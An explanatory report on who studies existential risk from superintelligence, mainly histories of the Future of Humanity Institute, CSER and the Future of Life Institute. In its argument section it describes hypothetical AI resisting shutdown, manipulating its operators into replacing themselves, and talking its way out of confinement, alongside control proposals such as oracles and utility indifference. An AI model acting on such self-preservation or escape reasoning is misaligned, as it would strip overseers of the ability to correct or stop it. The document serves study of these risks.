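# Who works on existential risk from superintelligence: research institutes, individuals, governments and human rights bodies compared

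## What the concern is and how to tell who holds it

Existential risk from superintelligence is the possibility that people build an AI system far more capable than they are, lose control of it, and either die out or permanently lose most of what humanity could have become. A handful of mathematicians, philosophers and programmers worked out the idea between the 1960s and the early 2000s. For roughly the next two decades, a few research institutes and individual writers did most of the work on it, while governments, the United Nations and human rights bodies focused mainly on AI's existing effects on people. In 2026 the UN's human rights chief, the UN Secretary-General and a parliamentary human rights committee all addressed the risk, so any claim that an organization ignores it now needs a date. Such a claim also needs a definition of "existential", which speakers use loosely, and a way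 to distinguish a remark from a commitment.

### What makes a risk existential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "existential risk" its usual meaning in *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly they affect them). Car theft is a personal risk that the owner can endure, while genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A thinning ozone layer is not an existential risk, and neither is a world war fought with conventional weapons, because humanity could eventually recover from it.

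Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, added time to the scale, so that the harm must reach all or almost all future generations, and divided existential risks into four classes. Humanity may go extinct early. It may survive but never reach technological maturity, which is roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that is feasible. It may reach maturity in a way that permanently wastes most of the possible value. Or it may reach maturity in good order and then ruin its prospects. A small group could therefore cause an existential catastrophe without killing anyone, if it used the first superintelligence to fix its own values on the world for ever. The philosopher Hilary Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the heat death of the universe will eventually end humanity anyway, so extinction is a catastrophe only if it comes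 early.

The last two of the four classes depend on a judgement about what a good future would be, as Bostrom concedes. This probably affects how officials write, because a civil servant can mention "human extinction" without taking a view on humanity's potential. A text that mentions extinction may therefore cover only part of the concept of existential risk.

Some critics reject the concept's priorities altogether. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that the definition sets the bar needlessly high and puts planet-wide mass suffering in a lesser class. Bostrom had already written that calling a risk endurable does not make it acceptable. That answers a charge of indifference but not the complaint about ranking, because he does rank existential risk higher. On the most conservative of his 2013 estimates of how many people could yet live, cutting existential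 risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. An official whose job is to defend people an agency has already wronged could accept the definition and still distrust that arithmetic.

### Why a superintelligence might escape control

Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at practically all cognitive tasks, a definition that Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made standard. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. Loss of control is when people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. It need not be existential. For example, a bank that cannot stop its trading program for an hour has lost control of it, but this does not endanger humanity. The argument that links superintelligence to an existential loss of control has four steps.

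The concern begins with how quickly AI could advance. Designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work could design better machines, which could design better ones again. The British mathematician I. J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) lists several routes to a sudden jump in capability: a conceptual breakthrough that lets AI run on far less hardware, AI that uses fast hardware to develop faster hardware, and AI that crosses a threshold beyond which it improves its own software faster and faster. Even a system that cost a fortune to develop could spread fast, because copying it would be cheap.

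The builders also have to give the system a goal, and they may choose badly. In Bostrom's example, they ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Yampolskiy stresses that a system could kill people out of indifference to their survival, without hating them.

People might be unable to switch off a superintelligent machine, because it could influence who operates it. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes Good's 1970 argument that the machine could recommend its own operators, advise that they be well paid, prefer older men with no fear for their jobs, and later replace them with robots. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge doubted that confinement would work either. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, asks the reader to imagine being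 locked in a house by keepers who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would surely think of "helpful advice" that happened to open the door. Vinge thought strict built-in rules might work, but he expected them to make a machine plainly weaker than its unrestricted rivals, which competition would then favour.

The last step in the argument is that nobody gets a second attempt. Institutions usually manage danger by watching what goes wrong, limiting the damage and improving the rules. Bostrom points out that this method doesn't work when the first failure leaves no chance to learn.

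A critic can reject any step in the argument. In 1993 Vinge allowed that the computers of the time might fall ten orders of magnitude short of the brain, in which case the runaway might never start, though doubts about hardware carry less weight now. Other philosophers grant that nobody has solved the control problem but see no reason for delay, because they expect researchers to solve it in time. Probability estimates do not settle the dispute. Bostrom thought it misguided to put the chance of existential disaster below 25%. By 2013 he was calling estimates of 10 to 20% for this century fairly typical among people who had studied the question, and adding that they relied heavily on subjective judgement. Both figures cover all causes, not just AI.

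### Three other worries about AI

Most official writing on AI concerns present harms rather than existential risk. These are the damage that AI already does, such as discrimination, surveillance and wrongful automated decisions. The Dutch tax authority, for example, used a risk-scoring program to pick out childcare-benefit claims for checking and wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Officials controlled the program throughout and could have stopped it at any time.

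Misuse is a separate concern, in which the system does what its user wants and the harm comes from the user's aims. For example, a swindler clones a young woman's voice and phones her father for money. Misuse could in principle become an existential risk, so Bostrom lists the deliberate release of destructive nanotechnology separately from "badly programmed superintelligence". He also distinguishes a small group that chooses a superintelligence's goals from a machine with faulty goals.

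An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without a person approving the attack, for example a drone that fires on any vehicle matching a stored pattern. Such a weapon needs little intelligence. The usual objections are that it will kill the wrong people and that nobody will be held responsible, and both hold even if superintelligence never arrives. Diplomats who discuss these weapons also speak of "human control", but a resolution on human control over drones is not a statement about superintelligence. To count in the comparison below, a text must mention extinction, a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, or a loss of control on that scale.

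### Who voiced it before the university centres

The worry is older than computers. Muehlhauser's timeline starts in 1863 with Samuel Butler, who feared that machines would supplant people and wanted all machines destroyed. It also includes Alan Turing's 1951 remark that we should expect machines to take control at some stage.

Good had worked with Turing on German codes during the war. When he published his paper, he held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. Later writers often quote the paper's line that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, but they tend to drop the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". They also leave out the opening sentence,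 in which Good claimed that human survival depended on building such a machine early. The founding text of the worry was therefore largely a recommendation to build the machine. Five years later, Good proposed that somebody start an association to consider the matter. Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* describes a biographical note Good wrote in 1998 for an award ceremony, where nobody read it aloud. By then, Barrat reports, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction" and thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

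Vinge was also fatalistic about politics. He expected superhuman intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, considered human extinction a possible result, and wrote that progress would continue even if every government understood and feared the threat.

The first organisation in this field was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which the self-taught researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The institute, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), states on its history page that the founders wanted to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, later gave its aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence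 explosion. MIRI now calls human extinction the default outcome of building smarter-than-human AI and wants all AI development to stop until somebody has solved the alignment problem, which is how to make such a system pursue what people intend.

None of these people needed a university centre to do this work. Even Bostrom was at Yale when his 2002 paper appeared, three years before he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

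### The actors, and how far each can go

Research institutes exist to study a question and publish on it. Individuals speak in their own names, whoever employs them. An official body is a government, legislature, public agency or intergovernmental organisation such as the UN. A human rights body has a mandate to monitor, interpret or promote human rights. Some human rights bodies are also part of an official body. For example, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights works inside the UN, and a parliamentary human rights committee sits inside a legislature. This report treats them separately from the rest of the UN or parliament because of their mandate.

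Bostrom argued in 2013 that safety from extinction is a global public good, so any country that pays for it captures only a small part of the benefit, and that most of the beneficiaries are not yet born. This gave reason to expect official bodies to be slow to act. In the same paper, he thought it possible that human rights movements would increasingly take up the concern.

Four levels of engagement help to measure how far a body has gone in responding to the risk: naming it, studying it, spending money on it, and imposing legal duties because of it.

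| Level | What Marland does | What looks similar but does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Naming | The technology minister tells parliament that superintelligent AI could end humanity. | She tells parliament that AI is an "existential threat" to Marland's newspapers. |
| Studying | Her ministry pays six scientists to report on whether operators could shut such a system down. | A report on AI in schools has one sentence on extinction. That is naming. |
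| Spending | Parliament votes 10 million a year for a laboratory that tests whether AI models resist shutdown. | A "safe AI" fund buys faster computers for hospitals. |
| Binding | A statute forbids companies to train the most capable models until a regulator has checked their shutdown controls. | Companies sign a voluntary pledge with the same wording, or parliament regulates biased hiring software. |

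A rough test is what would remain if the minister resigned the next morning. The speech would leave only a transcript, and the study would leave a document that her successor could shelve. The laboratory would keep its staff until the next budget, and the statute would keep restraining companies until parliament repealed it.

Vinge predicted the end of the human era at a 1993 symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored, and NASA kept the paper in its technical reports. NASA did not make the prediction itself, so it had hardly reached naming the concern, the lowest level on this scale.

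Not everyone can reach every level. A research institute cannot make binding rules, and a human rights commissioner usually has no power to legislate and little money for research. Publishing a serious study may be about the most a commissioner can do, while a government that does only that has chosen not to go further.

### What the records can show

A mission statement shows what an organisation intends, or wants supporters to think it intends, at the time of writing. The Singularity Institute's reversal shows the danger of assuming that an organisation's later aims were also its earlier ones. Mission statements are also unreliable as history. CSER's *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*, which announced plans for Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, says Good wrote his 1965 paper for *New Scientist*, but it appeared in the series *Advances in Computers*.

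Budgets are better evidence of priority, though the priority may be the funder's. At the Future of Humanity Institute, AI was among the risks that most worried the staff for years before it became a core research area. The institute's first major project, funded by the European Union, was on the ethics of human enhancement, and Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that researchers sometimes had to take on less relevant topics to bring in money. Someone who saw only the institute's accounts would have underestimated its concern about AI. Government accounts can lead readers to overestimate the concern, because a heading such as "AI safety" may cover anything from extinction to faulty chatbots.

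Signing an open letter takes a minute. A signature shows that someone is willing to endorse a statement publicly, but almost nothing about what they work on. It is stronger evidence of concern when the signer could lose a job over it. A missing signature is weak evidence of anything, because the person may have disliked the wording or never seen the letter.

Speeches and official reports fall in between. Several departments or member states often have to agree on the wording, so if "extinction" appears in such a text, nobody with a veto removed the word, but nobody has necessarily promised to act.

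Law is the strongest evidence of commitment, because legislators have accepted its drawbacks and given somebody the power to enforce it. But the enforcer still needs staff, and legislators may have passed the law for another purpose. Drafting, negotiation and transition periods can also take years, so a statute in force today reflects what worried its drafters some time ago, and the lack of one is weak evidence of what worries legislators now. For most hazards that delay is tolerable, because the legislature can amend the rules after the first accident.

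## Two university centres: the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

Oxford and Cambridge each set up a centre to study existential risk. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) operated at Oxford from 2005 until the university closed it on 16 April 2024. Cambridge announced the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012, and it is still open. Both centres also worked on pandemics, asteroids and many other subjects, so working out how much of each centre's work concerned superintelligence requires some counting.

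### A three-year project at Oxford

FHI began with a gift from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who wanted to pay for research on the future at Oxford. According to *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a November 2024 history by the journalist Ough, Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow in the Faculty of Philosophy when he heard about Martin's plan and made his case to the university's development office. The gift covered three years, and Bostrom hired three researchers.

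Sandberg recalls that other institutes Martin funded took on specific topics, while FHI was meant to look for long-term issues that cut across them. The aims he quotes from FHI's first website, in October 2005, were about how technology might change human beings and did not mention extinction or AI. FHI's early work on human enhancement fitted those aims and dealt mainly with ways to improve memory and intelligence.

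In 2008 FHI held a conference on global catastrophic risks, including AI, where Yudkowsky was among the speakers. Some of the institute's early work dealt with how to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg looked at safety studies of particle accelerators, which some people feared could destroy the planet. Suppose physicists put the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious mistake. The chance of a mistake then matters far more than the calculated figure. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall later used the fossil record to put an upper limit on how often natural hazards would wipe out a species like ours. The limit was low enough to suggest that most existential risk now comes from human activity, which is a reason to worry about new technologies before asteroids,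 though neither paper was about AI.

### The turn to AI

FHI's academic work turned to AI after 2009, when Bostrom began a book on existential risk. The chapter on AI grew so long that it became a separate book. Participants at the institute's first AI conference, in January 2011, received an early manuscript, and the speakers included Demis Hassabis, whose company DeepMind was then new. The institute hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

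The finished book, *Superintelligence* (2014), relies on two claims that FHI researchers had formalised. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so nobody can assume that a very intelligent machine will be kind. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different goals call for similar intermediate steps. A machine built to prove theorems and a machine built to make steel would both do better with more computers and worse if someone switched them off. Even a harmless-sounding goal could therefore bring a machine into conflict with its operators.

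Much of the technical research was on ways round this problem. One proposal was the "oracle", a system that answers questions and has no other contact with the world. It is safer than a free agent, though people might still act on a harmful answer. A machine with a goal also normally has a reason to resist shutdown, since it cannot reach the goal afterwards. Armstrong also worked on "utility indifference", which means adjusting the machine's scoring so that it expects the same score whether or not somebody presses the off switch, and so has nothing to gain by interfering. Other researchers tried to get machines to infer human values from people's choices.

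Eric Drexler, a senior researcher at FHI and an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, doubted the picture of a single machine pursuing a goal. He argued in 2019 that most useful work does not need such an agent, and that firms could get the same benefits and avoid some of the danger by using many separate AI services, each with a limited job. Sandberg thinks Drexler anticipated much of what came with language models. That was a fair reading in early 2024, but it is harder to defend now because firms have since put a lot of effort into autonomous agents.

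In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe started a programme at FHI on AI governance, which studies how governments and companies should manage AI even if somebody solves the technical problem. It grew into the institute's largest team. An earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman shows why the subject seemed pressing. In it, several teams race to build an advanced AI, and each can go faster by taking less care. If the winner takes everything, each team has a reason to take risks, even though an accident could hurt them all.

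FHI also surveyed AI researchers in 2017. The survey, led by Katja Grace, found that they expected human-level AI within a few decades and gave a non-trivial probability to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Sandberg does not think such surveys forecast well, but they do show that some of the people building AI shared the institute's worry.

When the Future of Humanity Institute closed, it left a list of its key papers online. The list contains 61 papers, not counting one duplicate entry. Seventeen of them, or 28%, come under AI safety or AI governance. All 17 date from 2012 or later, and they make up 39% of the 44 papers from that period. These shares are only a rough guide to how much of FHI's work concerned superintelligence. Some of the AI papers are about privacy or how to share the profits from AI, while some papers under other headings discuss existential risk in general,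 including from AI. The list also consists of papers that FHI considered important, which may not reflect how its staff spent their time.

### What *Superintelligence* changed

The book reached people building or funding AI. Ough reports that Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it publicly, and that Sam Altman, who would later run OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on AI risk. FHI's income rose substantially afterwards.

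AI engineers were initially sceptical that there was real science in AI safety. FHI's staff responded by publishing regularly at AI conferences, and some of their methods were widely adopted. Jan Leike, who had spent time at the institute, helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. According to Ough, every major language model now relies on this method.

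Sandberg credits the book with helping to start a worldwide conversation. It is hard to know how much of that conversation depended on Bostrom, because machine learning improved dramatically in the same decade and would have drawn attention to AI's dangers anyway. The praise from Musk and Altman is decent evidence that the book influenced technologists early, but there is much less evidence that it influenced officials at the time.

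### Advice to Parliament and the UN

Sandberg names eight FHI researchers who presented to the British Parliament. Their expertise extended beyond AI. Gregory Lewis and Cassidy Nelson, for example, worked on biological risk, and Michael Osborne was known for estimating how many jobs machines could take over. Dafoe spoke to the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence. FHI also worked with Finland's foreign ministry on a workshop that led to a 2017 report on diplomacy and existential risk.

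Officials appear to have become more receptive after the Covid-19 pandemic. FHI's biosafety team noticed the outbreak early, and its researchers set up a forecasting project that advised several governments. In 2021 the institute co-wrote *Future Proof*, a report on how Britain could prepare for extreme risks, which a government minister mentioned favourably in a speech. Some of its junior researchers went on secondment to government departments to advise on technology.

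Bostrom spoke at the UN in October 2015 about future technologies, including AI. Ord later advised the Secretary-General's staff on future generations and existential risk, and wrote a short piece for the *Human Development Report* that the UN published in 2020. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted Ord's book *The Precipice* to the General Assembly in 2021. The book covers pandemics and climate change as well as AI, so quoting it doesn't necessarily mean discussing superintelligence.

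### The organisations that came out of it

Dafoe's team left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Sandberg says the team left to escape restrictions that the Faculty of Philosophy's administration had imposed. GovAI's annual report for 2025 gives its age as ten years, which puts its founding a year or two earlier than Sandberg's history does. GovAI may be counting from an earlier strategic AI research centre that FHI helped to start in 2016.

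Grace and colleagues began the project that became AI Impacts, which gathers expert views on what to expect from AI. *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog that FHI staff helped start in 2006, led to LessWrong, an online forum where people have argued about AI risk for years. Former FHI staff also went to AI companies, think tanks and government agencies, and by the time FHI closed, the subject no longer depended on it. Sandberg acknowledges that FHI's outside associates often did most of the work of building these fields.

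### How Oxford closed the institute

FHI grew larger than the Faculty of Philosophy that housed it, and most of its researchers were not philosophers. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. FHI wanted to hire fast and work with companies and charities, and its staff found the university's procedures maddening. They once needed 308 emails to get a small grant into their account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

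In 2020 the faculty froze FHI's fundraising and hiring. According to Ough, the hiring freeze began late that year, and the university occasionally relaxed it after negotiation. Because FHI employed people on two- or three-year contracts, the freeze was enough to shrink it. Lead researchers and many of the junior staff left, and by mid-2022 the institute was back to its 2017 size. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, learned of the coming closure in March 2024, when a university IT worker asked for his computer back. FHI closed on 16 April.

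Sandberg writes that bureaucracy gradually suffocated FHI, but he also lists FHI's own mistakes. The institute put too little effort into university politics and its relationship with the faculty, misjudged several times how other parts of the university would take a message, and kept an informal structure for too long as it grew.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at FHI before he helped to set up CSER, was blunter. He wrote that the institute constantly suffered badly for being uncooperative. Ough describes small offences: staff used Gmail instead of the university's email, travelled without risk assessments and forgot to cancel a guest's SIM card, which left the faculty with the bill. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created FHI's training programme for young researchers, resigned. In a letter to Bostrom and the staff he praised Bostrom's ideas but said that he delegated badly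 and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, and Bostrom told Ough that this set the institute back by about a year.

FHI was also close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Ord had helped found it, and in 2021 FHI moved into a building with the Centre for Effective Altruism and similar charities. Many in the movement had come to accept longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a leading moral priority. In the summer of 2022, people from the building, including FHI staff, were travelling to the Bahamas, where the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was planning large gifts to longtermist causes. That autumn his business collapsed and his fraud came to light, which damaged the reputations of those associated with him.

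In January 2023, Bostrom apologised for an email he had sent to an internet mailing list in 1996, aged 23. In it he had written that black people were less intelligent than white people, and he had used a racial slur. Émile Torres, a former supporter of longtermism who had become a critic, had found the email, and Bostrom published it himself with the apology after learning that it was about to be made public. He repudiated the email, but he also wrote that whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups was outside his expertise. Torres and others saw the email and the apology as evidence that eugenics lay behind longtermism. Some FHI staff also disapproved of the apology.

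The university suspended Bostrom during its investigation and barred him from contacting his colleagues, which left FHI without a director for months. In August 2023 the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere.

The faculty imposed the freeze about two years before the scandals, so neither can explain it, though they may have made a rescue less likely. FHI's senior staff had discussed hiring a chief executive to run the institute, moving it to an Oxford college or the physics department, and leaving the university altogether, but none of these plans worked out. Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI and that the email played no part in the decision. Oxford has not contradicted his account.

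Sandberg provides some support for the university's explanation. He writes that a large part of FHI's biggest grant went unspent, partly because the faculty had limited capacity to process new hires. The Global Priorities Institute, which had similar interests but more conventional academic habits, was still working in the same faculty in late 2024, which counts against the idea that the philosophers simply disliked the subject. The most likely explanation is that FHI outgrew a faculty whose goodwill it had neglected, and then had few defenders left when the scandals came. But it is unclear why the faculty chose a freeze over a negotiated arrangement. Its chair declined to be interviewed, and the university has given only a brief statement.

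### How far to trust the insiders

Sandberg describes his final report as something like an oral history and warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. It is good evidence of what FHI's members thought they were doing and the order in which they took up different subjects. It is also credible where it is unflattering, as when Sandberg says that only about 30% of FHI's hires got an extension after their first contract.

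The report is weaker on FHI's influence. Sandberg writes that the UN invited Bostrom to address its 70th General Assembly, while Ough describes the same visit as a smaller event, a briefing to a UN committee. Sandberg also includes existential risk among the concepts that FHI invented, although FHI's own list marks Bostrom's paper on it as earlier work. Both slips make the institute look more important, and they are the kind people make when they look back fondly on a place where they worked for eighteen years.

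The omissions in Sandberg's account of the closure matter more. It does not mention the email, Bostrom's suspension, Cotton-Barratt's letter or Bankman-Fried. Someone who read only this account would think that bureaucracy alone had closed the institute. Ough fills these gaps, but he too relied mostly on FHI's staff and friends. Almost everything publicly known about the faculty's motives therefore comes from people who were angry with it. Nobody has written an oral history from the faculty's side, which might give a very different account.

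### Cambridge announces a centre

CSER's founders were Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal; Huw Price, who held Cambridge's Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy; and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The university announced the centre on 25 November 2012, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* entry. It had no premises or long-term funding at the time.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk spent the year after its 2012 announcement getting set up. A humanities research centre at Cambridge agreed to host it, Tallinn gave seed money, and Ó hÉigeartaigh ran it while still working for FHI. Stephen Hawking and other well-known academics lent their names to an advisory board. The first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, according to the centre's *About us* page. For nearly three years, the press could refer to Cambridge's centre on human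 extinction when it had almost no researchers of its own. Serious research on superintelligence at Cambridge probably began in about 2015, three years after the centre was announced.

CSER studies biological risks, environmental risks, risks from AI and how to manage dangerous technologies in general. Its researchers have also written about nuclear war, volcanoes and asteroids. They often bring in outside specialists. For example, CSER reported that 38 participants in one exercise compiled a list of 20 emerging issues in bioengineering, including gene drives in farming and malicious uses of chemicals that act on the brain. Such an exercise doesn't measure how likely these dangers are, but it can identify some that a small group of philosophers would miss.

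### AI's share of the work at Cambridge

Two periodic reports from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) describe the subject of every publication in the period they cover, so readers can count the publications by subject. *CSER Report January* (2022) lists nine papers and reports from the first three months of that year. Two are about AI, one on AI in agriculture and one on AI risk management. The others cover public health, planetary defence, global justice, the philosophy of Derek Parfit, Britain's resilience strategy, future threats to global health, and biosafety.

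The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER Report April*, which covers the period to August 2022, lists ten publications. Four are about AI: cooperation between machine-learning agents, the safety of machine learning in medicine, measures of AI performance, and military uses of AI. The other six are about the politics of the life sciences, the research agenda of the UN's climate panel, catastrophic climate change, computer models for sustainability, the science of existential risk, and huge volcanic eruptions.

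| Record | Publications | On AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHI key papers from before 2012 | 17 | 0 | 0% |
| FHI key papers from 2012 onwards | 44 | 17 | 39% |
| CSER, January to March 2022 | 9 | 2 | 22% |
| CSER, April to August 2022 | 10 | 4 | 40% |

Across CSER's two periods, 6 of 19 papers (32%) were about AI. The sample is so small that one more paper would move the share by several points, and eight months in 2022 may not be typical. The comparison with FHI is also rough, because FHI picked its best papers from two decades while CSER reported everything. Still, the similar figures suggest that AI made up roughly a third of each centre's published work once both were running.

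Further evidence comes from *A primer and some reflections on recent CSER work* (2022), an insider's overview by Matthijs Maas that concentrated on AI governance but included other subjects and policy work. Maas estimated that it covered less than half of what CSER had done in the previous few years.

The share for superintelligence must be lower because, judging by their subjects, none of the six AI publications from 2022 is mainly about a machine that escapes human control. Research on AI in farming or medicine deals with systems that people already use, though some lessons would carry over to more powerful ones.

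Some of CSER's work comes closer to the original worry. Its *Risks from Artificial Intelligence* page describes a project on the different forms that artificial general intelligence could take and the risks of each. One of the papers there, by John Burden and José Hernández-Orallo, treats generality, capability and control as matters of degree. This is a useful change from asking whether a system is superintelligent, because a developer could in principle measure how far a system's capability exceeds people's control over it.

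In September 2019 Shahar Avin, another CSER researcher, led a session at FHI that produced *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game in which players race to develop advanced AI. AI:FAR, an AI programme that CSER staff share with a neighbouring Cambridge centre, lists a 2024 paper by Avin and others on what such games can teach about AI races. The games do not predict what real governments would do, since the players risk nothing, but players do have to work through choices that the mathematical race model reduces to a single trade-off between speed and care.

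News headlines are a poor measure of how much a centre works on AI. Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published several AI papers in 2024, but none of ten consecutive headlines on its site between June and November that year was about AI. Many were about prizes, visitors and lectures.

### Cambridge's advice to officials

CSER says that European, Asian and American governments, technology companies and the UN have all sought its expertise. The example it gives is about climate change. It helped to organise workshops at the Vatican that contributed to the Pope's encyclical on the environment, published in June 2015. CSER's first postdoctoral researchers arrived a few months later, so its influence at that stage came largely from its founders.

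According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER Report September*, which covers the last four months of 2021, a House of Lords report on preparing for extreme risks and a UN report on disaster risk both featured the centre's work prominently.

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Safety, Security and Risk* page describes evidence on AI that researchers from the centre and CSER gave to several public bodies. In 2019 they answered requests from the European Commission's expert group on AI and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The evidence to the Commission drew on a report about malicious uses of AI, a concern separate from loss of control. The organisers of a UN town hall meeting on AI governance chose six of 108 submissions, including one from Haydn Belfield of the Cambridge programme. This is a fairly good sign that officials took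 the group seriously, although it does not show that anyone acted on the advice.

Belfield and Avin also contributed to a 2024 report on computing power with colleagues elsewhere, including Markus Anderljung of GovAI. The University of Cambridge's *Aim policies at ‘hardware’ to ensure AI safety, say experts* gives the report's main proposal, that chips and data centres may be the best targets for policies to reduce AI risk. The proposal is attractive because a regulator can count chips and visit a data centre, while copies of a program can be anywhere. It would suit a government worried about superintelligence as well as one that only wanted to keep AI from criminals, so official interest in it would not show which of these risks officials feared.

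### CSER in 2026

CSER now belongs to Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which opened in 2023 and also contains the Leverhulme centre and another AI research centre. The historian Matthew Connelly became CSER's director in July 2023, in a five-year post funded by a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit (Future of Life Institute, *University of Cambridge*). By 2025 the director was S. M. Amadae, a political scientist who specialises in nuclear security.

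In May 2026 Amadae launched an open course and textbook on nuclear weapons with colleagues in Cambridge and Helsinki. In the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines, here's what you need to know*, she warns of a new arms race. The piece mentions AI once, when she says that leaders may have about 15 minutes to decide on nuclear war and might defer to AI systems, some of which tend to favour rapid escalation. A March 2026 copy of CSER's homepage, kept by the Longterm Wiki, shows a new paper on AI and the acquisition of biological weapons beside one that models how people would move after a volcanic eruption.

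In these examples AI makes some other danger worse, while the danger in the 2012 announcement was AI itself. A homepage and one article are not enough to show that CSER has stopped working on loss of control, particularly as the neighbouring centres share its AI researchers. But in 2026 CSER publicly emphasises nuclear risk, while much of the rest of the world has been discussing AI.

### The two centres compared

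Both centres had a wide scope. FHI's staff changed subjects when they thought another mattered more or when other researchers had taken theirs up, which is why they moved from human enhancement to AI. CSER worked on several subjects at once. This difference probably helped FHI recognise the importance of AI sooner and made CSER less dependent on being right about it.

FHI typically produced concepts and arguments, often ones that other academics at first found eccentric. Bostrom looked for very able people who would work without an established method, and tried to protect them from teaching and committees. CSER has relied more on workshops, surveys of expert opinion and joint reports. This approach is less likely to produce an idea like the orthogonality thesis, but outsiders can check it more easily because they can see which specialists took part.

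The two centres also differed in their position within their universities. FHI answered to a single department with its own idea of good research. CSER had a Cambridge professor and the Astronomer Royal among its founders, and it now sits in an institute meant for interdisciplinary work. It has also written six-monthly reports for a management board and published versions of them, whereas FHI held very few planning meetings. CSER also had links to effective altruism. Maas first gave his 2022 overview as a talk at an effective altruism gathering in the Bahamas. Links to that movement were therefore not enough by themselves to close a university centre.

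It is difficult to say which centre was closer to officials. FHI had the more striking individual contacts, with a prime minister quoting Ord and young researchers working inside departments. CSER has more formal evidence to public bodies on record. The clearest cases of officials using either centre's work concern disasters in general, pandemics or the climate. The Cambridge researchers' evidence on AI was largely about standards and misuse, which public bodies had already asked about.

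## The Future of Life Institute, open letters and the people who sign them

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) campaigns, lobbies and makes grants, and unlike the two university centres it publishes little academic research of its own. It is best known for its open letters. Since 2015, FLI and other groups have organised a series of signed statements about AI, which show who was willing to voice concern publicly, when, and how much action they called for.

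### A campaigning institute

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its launch event at MIT in May 2014, according to its *Our history*. Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute* names five founders: the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre; Jaan Tallinn, who had also helped found the Cambridge centre; Viktoriya Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind; and Meia Chita-Tegmark, a postdoctoral scholar at Tufts University. FLI's *Our people* lists all five as board members, with Tegmark as chair and Aguirre as chief executive. Krakovna coordinated the volunteers who ran FLI in its early days, and she sits on its board while working for Google, one of the companies FLI wants to restrain.

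At first, FLI mainly tried to get research started. In January 2015 it brought AI developers from universities and companies to Puerto Rico to meet economists, lawyers and ethicists. Later that year it opened what it calls the world's first peer-reviewed grant programme for AI safety. A few large gifts have paid for much of its work. FLI still funds doctoral and postdoctoral fellowships in technical safety, and others on US-China AI governance.

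FLI has since put more of its effort into policy. The EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* entry lists advocacy at the UN, in the US government and in EU institutions. In late 2025 FLI was recruiting a policy lead in Britain and representatives in South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. In February 2026 it launched what it called a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation across the United States. It now has more than 35 full-time staff and describes itself as the world's oldest and largest AI think tank, though its claim to be the oldest is doubtful because MIRI dates from 2000.

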